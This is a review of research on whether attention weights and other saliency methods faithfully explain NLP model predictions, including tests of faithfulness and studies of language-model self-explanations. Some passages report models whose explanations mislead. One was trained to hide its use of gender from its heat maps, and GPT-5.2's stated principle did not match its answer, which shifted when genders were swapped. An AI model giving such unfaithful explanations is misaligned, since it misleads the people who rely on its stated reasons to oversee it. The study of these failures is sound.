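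Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether an explanation must be unique depends on its purpose. They agreed that requiring uniqueness makes sense if the explanation has to show how the model gets from its input to its output, which is what Jain and Wallace wanted. But if a plausible story about the decision is enough, there can be several, and people should judge how good each one is.

For the model with "awful" and "terrible", an explanation that cites only one of the two words is true but incomplete. The same might be true of an explanation that cites only "waste" or only "was". One would have to delete the words to find out, because changing the attention weights doesn't settle the question.

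### Four tests of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed their own tests and ran them on the same kind of LSTM. In one, they trained the classifier with uniform attention weights, so that every hidden state counted equally. The table's left columns compare the F1 scores of this version and the normal one. The right columns give the results of the test with a simpler model, described below.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simpler model, LSTM's weights | Simpler model, adversary's weights |
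| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

On AG News, learned weights improved the score by only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets from their other tests. On this view, Jain and Wallace's results for those datasets are weak evidence about attention, because the model could do the task without learning useful weights.

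A model trained with attention may, however, depend on it even if the dataset does not require it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On IMDB, a model that used uniform attention weights throughout training lost 0.8 points of accuracy, while a model trained normally and given uniform weights only afterwards lost 6.3 points. The heat map is supposed to explain the normally trained model, which does use its weights.

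To measure how much attention weights vary by chance, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on the film-review sentences, so a very different set of weights there is unusual. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between training runs. This makes Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives less remarkable in that case, but a heat map that changes with the random seed is not a reassuring explanation either.

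For the test with a simpler model, they took the attention weights of the trained LSTM and imposed them on a network that processes each word separately. On IMDb this network scored 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with uniform weights. The order was the same on the other three datasets. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, even for a model that can't see the context.

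This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because it shows that the highlighted words help a different model, not that the LSTM relied on them. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it assigned the weights. If it tends to put weight on favourable words in reviews it classifies as favourable, the weights can pass some information about its prediction to the simpler network.

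The remaining test meets the objection that nobody had shown a model with misleading weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷᵦ) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ αᵦ)

where a stands for the adversary and b for the original model. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the second difference counts. The adversary has to compute its weights with one set of parameters for all texts, so it has much less freedom than a separate search for every text.

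Such models exist. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original's by an average of 0.014. Its weights had a JSD of 0.405 from the original's, where the maximum is about 0.69. Adversaries for the other three datasets also matched the original models' scores at distances above 0.4. Adversaries with weights further from the original's tended to match its predictions less closely, and Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate the weights. In one review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search moved all the weight to a single unrelated token, while the trained adversary spread substantial weight over several tokens.

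Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed the adversary's weights on the simpler network. Its F1 score on IMDb fell to 0.700, below the 0.863 it had reached with uniform weights. The adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones only on the anemia records. They took this as evidence that normal training leads attention to something meaningful that an adversary can't easily reproduce.

The same result can also count against heat maps. The adversary whose weights scored 0.700 in the simpler network was an accurate classifier, with an F1 score of 0.905. It worked because its hidden states contained information from other positions, and a heat map of its weights would have highlighted words of little use for the task. So an LSTM can classify well while its heat map misleads, and a user can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of model they have. This may not cast doubt on the original model's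 heat map, since two models with the same predictions may reason differently. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg examined the assumption that such models reason the same way.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a prediction may have several explanations and that other forms of attention may do better. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative weights exist and said this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation of a prediction. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a short article for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against applying one answer to every case, because how faithfully attention explained predictions had varied with the task and dataset. They also agreed that a heat map can mislead when hidden states mix several words.

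### Does disagreement between measures prove anything?

Neither side questioned whether attention should be tested by its correlation with gradients and leave-one-out scores. If there is a single correct ranking, two rankings that disagree can't both be right, but their disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. There may also be no single correct ranking, as with the leave-one-out scores and Shapley values of "awful", "terrible" and "slow".

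Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, therefore applied the same standard to saliency methods. They compared five newer ones, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of a text, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. Across two models and five datasets, the saliency methods had an average τ of only 0.22 with one another and 0.17 with attention. If weak correlation ruled out attention, it would also rule out most of the saliency methods.

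The averages hide a large difference between the models, which is clearer in the longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022). The table below gives its results for IMDB, leaving out two pairs of saliency methods that would agree in any case because one method in each pair is built on the other. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, the study used attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers.

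| Model | Unrelated saliency methods with one another | Attention with saliency methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.56–0.74 | 0.20–0.25 |
| DistilBERT | 0.07–0.14 | 0.13–0.25 |

Jain and Wallace's observation holds for the LSTM, the kind of model in the original dispute. Saliency methods that work in different ways rank the words similarly, while attention ranks them differently. This suggests that attention doesn't measure what those methods measure, which is how the output responds to changes in the words. It doesn't by itself show that attention is unfaithful in every sense. The comparison isn't useful for DistilBERT, because the saliency methods don't produce similar rankings there. Attention even agrees slightly better with those methods than they do with one another.

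τ can be close to zero even when heat maps look similar to a reader. For one sentence from the data, "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and their heat maps looked much alike, but the average τ between them was 0.01. The methods roughly agreed on the top words and disagreed on the order of the rest, which few readers would look at.

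Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation and instead have people check whether explanations fit their intuition. This would replace a weak test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility. More usefully, Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that comparing methods by rank correlation works only if one of them is already close to ideal.

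Mathematical analysis can show what each score measures without treating one of them as correct. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived formulas for gradient and LIME scores in a single-layer transformer and compared them with its attention weights. In one example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, while the other methods all ranked a different word first. They concluded that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than attention weights, partly because some of these scores can show that a word counts against a class. They thought the 2019 experiments and the replies to them had neither proved nor disproved that attention explains predictions.

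### Tasks with a second text

Vashishth and colleagues thought the dispute had concentrated on the wrong task. They argued that an attention weight in a single-text classifier is a gate that lets more or less of a state through, and that it doesn't reflect the reasons for a prediction. In question answering and translation, the scoring formula has an extra term, which lets the weight represent a relation between two texts.

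Making the attention weights uniform during both training and testing lowered accuracy on four single-text datasets by about half a point on average. On SNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence implies another, accuracy fell from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent. In English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 31.3 to 20.9. Shuffling the attention weights of trained models also reduced performance far more in tasks with two texts than in tasks with one.

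The loss on SNLI, however, occurs because uniform weights remove the second sentence from the computation. In the design that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's states, and the second sentence affects only the weights. With three possible answers, guessing would also give about 33.9 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that attention is necessary in this design, but not that the word with the highest weight is responsible for the answer.

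Other experiments in the study address that question more directly. Erasing the state with the highest weight had a much larger effect than erasing a random one in tasks with two texts, but usually only a slightly larger one in single-text tasks. Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction, using 100 samples per task with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. For film reviews with shuffled weights, the annotators mostly found the top words meaningless, yet 84 per cent of the predictions were still correct. Shuffling mattered more on bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, where only 24 per cent were correct.

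Even so, Jain and Wallace's correlations were no better on such tasks. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.20 on the CNN questions and 0.23 on the simplest bAbI questions, compared with 0.37 on film reviews. A model can depend heavily on its attention weights even when they rank the words quite differently from how much each word affects the output, because the weights apply to hidden states that combine several words.

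The division between tasks also doesn't fully hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, performance dropped considerably even on single texts, because every layer uses attention to build its states. In the language models of 2026, whether attention or gradients score as more faithful depends on the model and the language. *ICE* gave gradients 73.4 per cent and attention 59.6 per cent for one model in French, but gave attention 82.7 per cent and gradients 80.4 per cent for another in German.

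## April 2020: Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithful from convincing explanations

The 2019 dispute was partly about whether an explanation has to be accurate about the model or only believable. In an April 2020 opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers often confused these two properties, faithfulness and plausibility, and should treat them separately. They added that most papers didn't name the property they were evaluating.

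Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on justifications written by people, writes a justification for each decision. These justifications will sound human, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the system made the decision. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe the two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. If we asked readers which words they would rely on and presented their answers as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

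An implausible explanation is therefore hard to interpret. If a heat map of a film review highlights "the" and "a", the map may be wrong, or the classifier may rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data. Anyone who rejects the map because it looks silly may be discarding evidence of a fault in the classifier.

Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that medical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning.

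### The judge and the reoffending prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of this confusion with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether someone will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here.

Making an unfaithful explanation more convincing makes it more harmful. Suppose an explanation cites a defendant's earlier convictions, but the model relied on the defendant's postcode. A judge who would have dismissed a prediction based on a postcode now gives it weight. With no explanation, the judge would have known that the reasons were missing, and an unconvincing explanation might have made the judge suspicious.

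Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give very little attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender for its predictions. A user checking its heat maps for bias would have been wrongly reassured. The law also sometimes requires accurate reasons, for example when an American lender refuses credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines this case.

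Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a further criterion, actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make decisions and act on them. They think the explanations that language models write for their own answers can be highly actionable even though their faithfulness is questionable. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. To resolve this conflict, they propose treating these texts as arguments for a person to assess, not as reports of the model's reasoning. This would help the judge only if the judge knew to read them that way.

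### Five rules for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg drew up five rules for evaluating explanations.

| Rule | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| State whether the test is for faithfulness or plausibility. | Each needs its own methods, and confusing them is harmful. |
| Don't ask people to judge the quality of the explanation. | People don't know how the model reasoned, so their judgements measure plausibility. |
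| Don't rely on correct answers supplied by people. | A method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human answers reflect what the model should do. |
| Don't trust claims that a model is inherently interpretable. | Such a claim needs the same tests as any other explanation. |
| Don't infer faithfulness from how well users perform a task. | Users may do better only because explanations look more convincing when the model is right. |

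The film-review classifier without mixing shows why human answers are a poor standard. It wrongly labelled "not a good film" as positive, mainly because of "good". A person marking the decisive words would choose "not" and "good" together. A heat map that highlighted only "good" would explain the error better, but it would score lower for leaving out "not".

Sun's thesis measures faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness separately, and counts agreement with human highlights only as evidence of plausibility. It compares highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between agreement with human highlights and comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the highlighted text is removed. Treating human agreement as a measure of faithfulness would have hidden this trade-off.

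Lyu and colleagues consider the first three rules the most important. They set aside the rule about inherent interpretability because it concerns a type of model rather than a method of evaluation, and the rule about users' performance because it resembles the ban on human judgement. The resemblance is only partial, because an experimenter can avoid asking people to judge an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from users' test scores, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system.

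### Random words and random punctuation

The system displays a heat map with every prediction. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right.

Suppose the model correctly classifies 80 of 100 reviews as positive or negative, and its users have no other information. If they accept every answer, they get 80 right. If they accept the answers with highlighted words and reverse those with highlighted punctuation, they get all 100 right. The highlights are useful because they indicate whether each answer is correct. But a heat map is supposed to show which words the model used, and these highlights don't, because the system chose the particular words and punctuation marks at random.

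Jacovi and Goldberg call the scenario extreme, but their further claim that any correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance is too strong. Suppose the system highlights punctuation for 16 of the 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Plausibility still correlates with accuracy, but a user who reverses all 24 answers corrects 8 and makes 16 correct ones wrong, which leaves 72 right. A sensible user would ignore the highlights and stay at 80. One system with useful but meaningless highlights is enough to support the rule, so the rule doesn't depend on this claim.

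Poor results with users don't show that an explanation is unfaithful either. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups. Eight groups each saw a different kind of explanation for an image classifier's predictions, and the ninth saw none. Five of the explanations were heat maps, which raised trust and reliance no more than showing no explanation did. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heat maps at 1.5 to 2.1 and that of explanations based on concepts or contrasts at 6.1 to 7.4.

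Akula and Zhu concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. But they deliberately chose a task on which they assumed the maps were faithful, so their result concerns how useful the maps are to people. They also used "attention" loosely, since one of the five methods was LIME and their network, VGG-16, has no attention mechanism.

### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against relying on human judgement because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it wouldn't need the explanation. Goldberg later helped to test how well people can tell what a model relied on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the reasoning that two language models wrote while solving simple maths problems. In each of the 50 questions, participants had to identify which of four earlier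 sentences the model had depended on to write a marked sentence. The researchers had established the answer by removing earlier sentences one at a time and letting the model continue.

Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right on only 40 per cent of those questions.

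In one problem about a runner, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence contained that figure, but removing that sentence made no significant difference. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The test may exaggerate how badly people misunderstand the reasoning, because it counts any change of meaning in the next sentence, even if the model would have mentioned the 60 metres a little later. It still shows that agreement among readers is weak evidence that they are right.

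*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) departs from Jacovi and Goldberg's ban on human judgement. Four people labelled the faithfulness of 100 reasoning traces from robot-control data, and the study used their labels to check an AI judge, Google's Gemini. Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on which link in the reasoning they were judging. So Gemini can replace a human annotator, but it may also share the annotators' mistakes about the model.

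Plausible explanations can mislead AI judges too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 11 judges on answers about images. Explanations led the judges to rate wrong answers more highly and, in one comparison, lowered their reliability by 22.7 percentage points. The judges were assessing whether the answers were correct, not whether the explanations were faithful, but the result gives no reason to expect that replacing people with a model would solve the problem.

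The argument against human judgement doesn't hold when the model's rule is known. Anyone who has read the formula for the model with "awful", "terrible" and "slow" can see that "slow" explains little of its score. Nobody needs a heat map for such a simple model, but it is good for testing a method before applying it to models that nobody understands. A person or a program can compare the explanation with the known rule, without having to judge whether it looks reasonable.

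Lyu and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, using either a transparent model, such as a decision tree, or training data with a planted clue that the model has to use. They warn that a method can pass on a simple model and still fail on a realistic one.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) applies the idea to credit decisions. It treats each explanation as a rule and checks whether the rule also covers people the model would reject. Suppose a model approves applicants who have a high income and no missed payments. The explanation "high income" would also cover high-income applicants with missed payments, each of whom counts as a false positive. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8, 15.7 and 3.3 per cent on three datasets, while the rule-based explanations had none. This test detects only explanations that are too broad. "High income, no missed payments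 and a landline" would pass, although the landline is irrelevant.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a test must also be independent of the explanation it checks. In the systems it discusses, one component describes a model's internal state in words, and another reconstructs the state from that description. The two are trained together, so they could develop a private code in which gibberish allows a perfect reconstruction. An accurate reconstruction would then show that the words carry information about the state, but not that they explain it to a reader.

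### Predicting the model's output

Jacovi and Goldberg's survey of existing tests also includes forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. They list this test under fidelity, how closely decisions derived from an explanation match the model's own.

Forward simulation follows the rules as written, because nobody rates the explanation and the score depends on what the model did, not on the correct answer. But the system with random highlights would pass the test. A reader who sees that a review is negative and that the highlights are punctuation marks can infer that the model called it positive. After learning this code, the reader could predict every output without knowing anything about how the model works.

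Lyu and colleagues call this problem label leakage, because the explanation reveals the output without describing the reasoning. They also worry that human participants may fail to predict the output because they don't understand a faithful explanation, and that participants may find it hard to ignore their own view of the right answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore prefer to derive the prediction directly from the explanation or to have another model make it.

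Asking about a different input reduces the leakage. A reader who learns from an explanation that a model reverses the sign of whatever "not" accompanies can predict its output for "not bad" after seeing only "not good". Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 people and the language model GPT-4. The participants saw the model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

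Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. As in the judge's case, though on a smaller scale, the explanations increased confidence far more than understanding. Hong and Roth describe the ability to predict a model as a special case of faithfulness, but they don't claim that the explanations are faithful.

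Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used five language models in place of people. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's framework but consider its practical details underspecified, and they propose this measure:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. The same formula gives a gain of about 5 per cent for the people in Hong and Roth's study, although the tasks and models were different.

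They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the gain fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent, and the difference was similarly small for the other model families. The unrelated model had no access to the original model's reasoning, so most of the gain doesn't depend on it. The remaining few points are better evidence that the explanations reflect something internal to the model.

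About 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, its answer changed to swerving.

Simulation on new inputs is therefore a legitimate test, but it measures what an explanation conveys to a particular reader. An improvement in the reader's predictions is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that it exceeds what an outsider's explanation would achieve, and predictions may fail to improve because of the reader rather than the explanation.

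### Models that are interpretable by design

With the rule about inherent interpretability, Jacovi and Goldberg respond to Cynthia Rudin, a statistician and computer scientist who argued in 2018 for models that are interpretable by design instead of explanations added to opaque ones. They note that some researchers had regarded attention as inherently interpretable until the 2019 studies cast doubt on it. The rule matters when the explanation is a summary or a single component of the model, because there is little to test when the explanation is the whole model, such as a short list of rules.

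*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) claims inherent interpretability for Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model has a layer of concepts just before its output, and its training data was labelled from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The score of each possible output word is an exact sum that shows how much each concept contributed. The model was also trained to handle hidden tokens, so deleting a token to test an explanation doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of input.

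Madsen and colleagues set out conditions that a faithful explanation has to meet and build them into the training. However, an exact sum doesn't guarantee that each contribution is labelled accurately. In the film-review example, the contributions also added up exactly, but the largest, listed under "good", partly reflected the word "not". Similarly, a concept's contribution may be exact while its name poorly describes what the model is responding to. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts match their names more closely as models grow, on measures they defined themselves. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, researchers would also have to test these explanations as they test explanations of ordinary models.

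## April 2020: the three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

The five rules mostly concern what researchers should avoid. To test faithfulness, researchers also need a way to compare an explanation with a model's reasoning, and in 2020 there was no agreed definition of a model's reasoning or of when two models reason alike. Researchers had devised various tests, each with its own working definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed these tests and traced them to three assumptions, which they named the model, prediction and linearity assumptions.

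Jacovi and Goldberg drew the assumptions from other people's work and did not defend them. They left the debate about whether the assumptions are valid to later research, and wrote of the linearity assumption that "we do not necessarily endorse it". The debate matters because when an explanation fails a test, the explanation may be unfaithful or the assumption behind the test may be false.

### Same predictions, same reasoning

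According to the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is hard to dispute that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions, if "reasoning" covers the whole computation from input to output. But the converse is false, because models that reason differently can make the same predictions.

Lyu and colleagues refute it with sorting algorithms. Two programs can sort the list [3, 1, 2] in different ways. One repeatedly picks the smallest number left, so it picks 1, then 2, then 3. The other takes the numbers in their original order and inserts each in its place among those already sorted, so its sorted list grows from [3] to [1, 3] to [1, 2, 3]. The programs produce the same output for every possible list, but a correct description of how one works is wrong about the other.

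Jacovi and Goldberg derive a corollary from the model assumption, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The corollary depends on the false claim that models that make the same decisions must reason the same way. Suppose every negative review in a dataset contains both the word "awful" and the rating "1/10", and no positive review contains either. One classifier relies on the word and another relies on the rating, so they agree on the whole dataset. A method that highlights "awful" for the first classifier and "1/10" for the second shows a real difference between them, yet it would count as unfaithful under the corollary.

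Jacovi and Goldberg cite a test by Wiegreffe and Pinter as an example that uses this corollary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary that made nearly the same predictions as the original model with different attention weights. The two models agreed closely on a set of test reviews, but that doesn't show that they would agree on every possible text. The classifiers in the example also agree on their dataset, yet they would disagree about "awful start, 9/10". The inference from the same predictions to the same reasoning is therefore even weaker here than for the sorting programs.

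The corollary also favours methods that depend only on a model's outputs, such as leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. These methods always give the same scores to two models that agree on every text, whereas attention weights come from inside the model and can differ. A test of whether explanations reflect reasoning is therefore passed automatically by methods that use no information about how the model computes its output. That would be acceptable if faithfulness required accuracy only about how outputs depend on inputs, but Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires more.

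Lyu and colleagues consider it more sensible to randomise the model's weights, which changes its predictions, and check whether the explanation changes too. This check needs only the sound half of the model assumption, which is that models that make different predictions can't have the same reasoning.

### Fidelity

The sound half also supports a second corollary, that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Researchers can apply it directly when the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. They then compute its fidelity, the accuracy with which it copies the original:

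fidelity = number of inputs on which the two agree / number of inputs

A tree that gives the classifier's label for 95 of 100 reviews has a fidelity of 0.95. The five disagreements prove that the tree differs from the classifier in some way, but the other 95 reviews don't prove that it reasons like the classifier on them. In the example above, a tree has perfect fidelity to the classifier even though the tree checks for "1/10" and the classifier looks for "awful".

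A copy with high fidelity can also leave out the most interesting part of a model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. For numerical predictions, fidelity is measured by R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the copy reproduces. The copy's fidelity was 0.92. When the models were compared with the actual costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.67 for the copy, and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model trained on the costs.

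The copy's poor predictions don't by themselves make it unfaithful, but the copy failed to reproduce what made the network better than the ordinary linear model. Someone who wanted to know why the network was better would learn little from a copy with a fidelity of 0.92.

### Similar inputs, similar reasoning

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while proving it might require checking every possible input.

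In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) devised a test of this kind for images. They shift the pixels of every image by the same constant and adjust the network so that its output stays the same. A neuron in the first layer computes z = w · x + b, where x holds the pixel values, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. Changing the bias to b − w · m exactly cancels a shift of m. The table shows a neuron with weights of 2 and 1, an image of two pixels, and a shift of −1.

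| | Original network | Adjusted network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel values | 1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron's output z | 2 | 2 |
| Gradients | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 2 and 0 | 0 and −1 |

The output and the gradients are the same in both networks. The last row shows a common saliency score, the gradient multiplied by the input. In the original network the left pixel gets all the credit, but in the adjusted network its score is zero and the right pixel's score is negative.

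Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in the original version and from −1 to 0 in the adjusted one. Plain gradients passed the test, but gradient times input failed. Integrated Gradients, which measures importance relative to a reference image, failed when the reference was all zeros and passed when it was a black image. The team could also choose a shift that made a picture of their own, such as a drawing of a cat, appear in a digit's heat map.

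This test compares two networks, but it avoids the objection from sorting algorithms because both networks perform the same calculations once the first layer has computed its sums. However, a method can fail the test without being wrong about either network. A pixel value of 0 means black in the original version and white in the adjusted one, so Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros compares the digit with a black image in the original and a white image in the adjusted version. Each heat map may be correct for its own comparison but would still mislead a reader who doesn't know the reference.

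Other tests change the input slightly and leave the model alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all inputs x′ close to x

Here e(x) is the list of importance scores for input x. If a change of size 0.1 in the input can move the scores by 0.5, L is at least 5. No value of L is right for every purpose, so they use it only to compare methods. In one case they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The classifier's probability for the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heat map changed markedly. Methods that work by altering the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient methods.

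An unstable explanation may still be correct. Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in the length of the fur. A model could recognise one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears, with equal confidence, and a faithful explanation would then have to differ between the photographs. Almost identical reasoning can also lead to opposite labels. If a classifier labels a review negative whenever its score exceeds 0.5, reviews scoring 0.49 and 0.51 receive different labels.

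Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't. If the goal is to find a fault in the model, they think it's reasonable for the explanation to include any background noise that affected the output. If the goal is to understand the model more generally, they would focus on the inputs it uses consistently, and might require the explanation to be more stable than the model. That extra stability conflicts with faithfulness, because the explanation would omit something that influenced the prediction. Lyu and colleagues don't recommend robustness as a test of faithfulness, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

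For text, it is not even clear which inputs are similar. One can brighten a pixel by a thousandth, but the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a character. "Not a good film" and "now a good film" differ by one letter and have opposite meanings. "Not a good film" and "a poor film" mean nearly the same, but a heat map can highlight "not" only in the first.

Working with embeddings doesn't solve the problem. Two words that people consider synonyms may be far apart in the model's representation, and a small random change to an embedding may produce a vector that corresponds to no word. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have a weaker version of L for such data, which compares an input only with real examples from the test set within a chosen distance. They used it on about 600 records of criminal defendants. A long review may have no other example close enough for a meaningful comparison.

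### Independent contributions

Heat maps depend on the linearity assumption. It has two parts: some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. The corollary is cautious and allows only that heat maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances". In symbols, the assumption holds exactly if the output is a sum with one term for each token:

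f(x) = c₀ + c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)

Deleting a token then removes its term and changes nothing else. A token's effect is the same whichever other tokens are present, so its leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value, and "the most important token" has a definite meaning. A slightly weaker condition is enough for an arg-max explanation, namely that the same token has the largest effect in every combination of the others, even if the size of that effect varies.

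To check whether two tokens contribute independently, one can delete them separately and together:

I = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both)

If the contributions are independent, I is 0. For the model that reverses the sign of the word "not" accompanies and outputs 0 for an empty text, "not good" gives −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. For the model in which either "awful" or "terrible" is enough, a text with both words gives 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90. So interaction and redundancy both break the assumption, and neither is unusual in ordinary language.

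Erasure tests use the linearity assumption to check a heat map's accuracy. If the map is right, removing the tokens it ranks highest should change the output a lot, and removing those it ranks lowest should change it little. When the assumption is false, as in texts that repeat the same evidence, the result is hard to interpret.

### Which assumption each attention test relied on

Jacovi and Goldberg use the assumptions to classify several of the 2019 experiments on attention: the search for alternative weights, the trained adversary and the erasure tests. They don't discuss the correlation tests, which fit best under the linearity assumption. Those tests look for one correct ranking of the words, and such a ranking is guaranteed to exist if the words contribute independently.

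| Test | Researchers | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlating attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores | Jain and Wallace | Linearity |
| Finding other weights that give the same output for the same text | Jain and Wallace | Prediction |
| Training a second model with the same predictions and other weights | Wiegreffe and Pinter | Model |
| Erasing the hidden states with the highest weights | Serrano and Smith | Linearity |

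Jain and Wallace didn't have to define similar texts, because their search left the text unchanged. But their use of the prediction assumption has another weakness. When they moved the attention weight from "waste" to "was", they changed the final sum that produces the output. The classifier therefore reached the same decision on the same text by a different calculation, which the assumption rules out. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to this change because the altered weights no longer belonged to the trained model. They trained a complete second model instead, but the comparison then needed the model assumption, which sorting algorithms refute.

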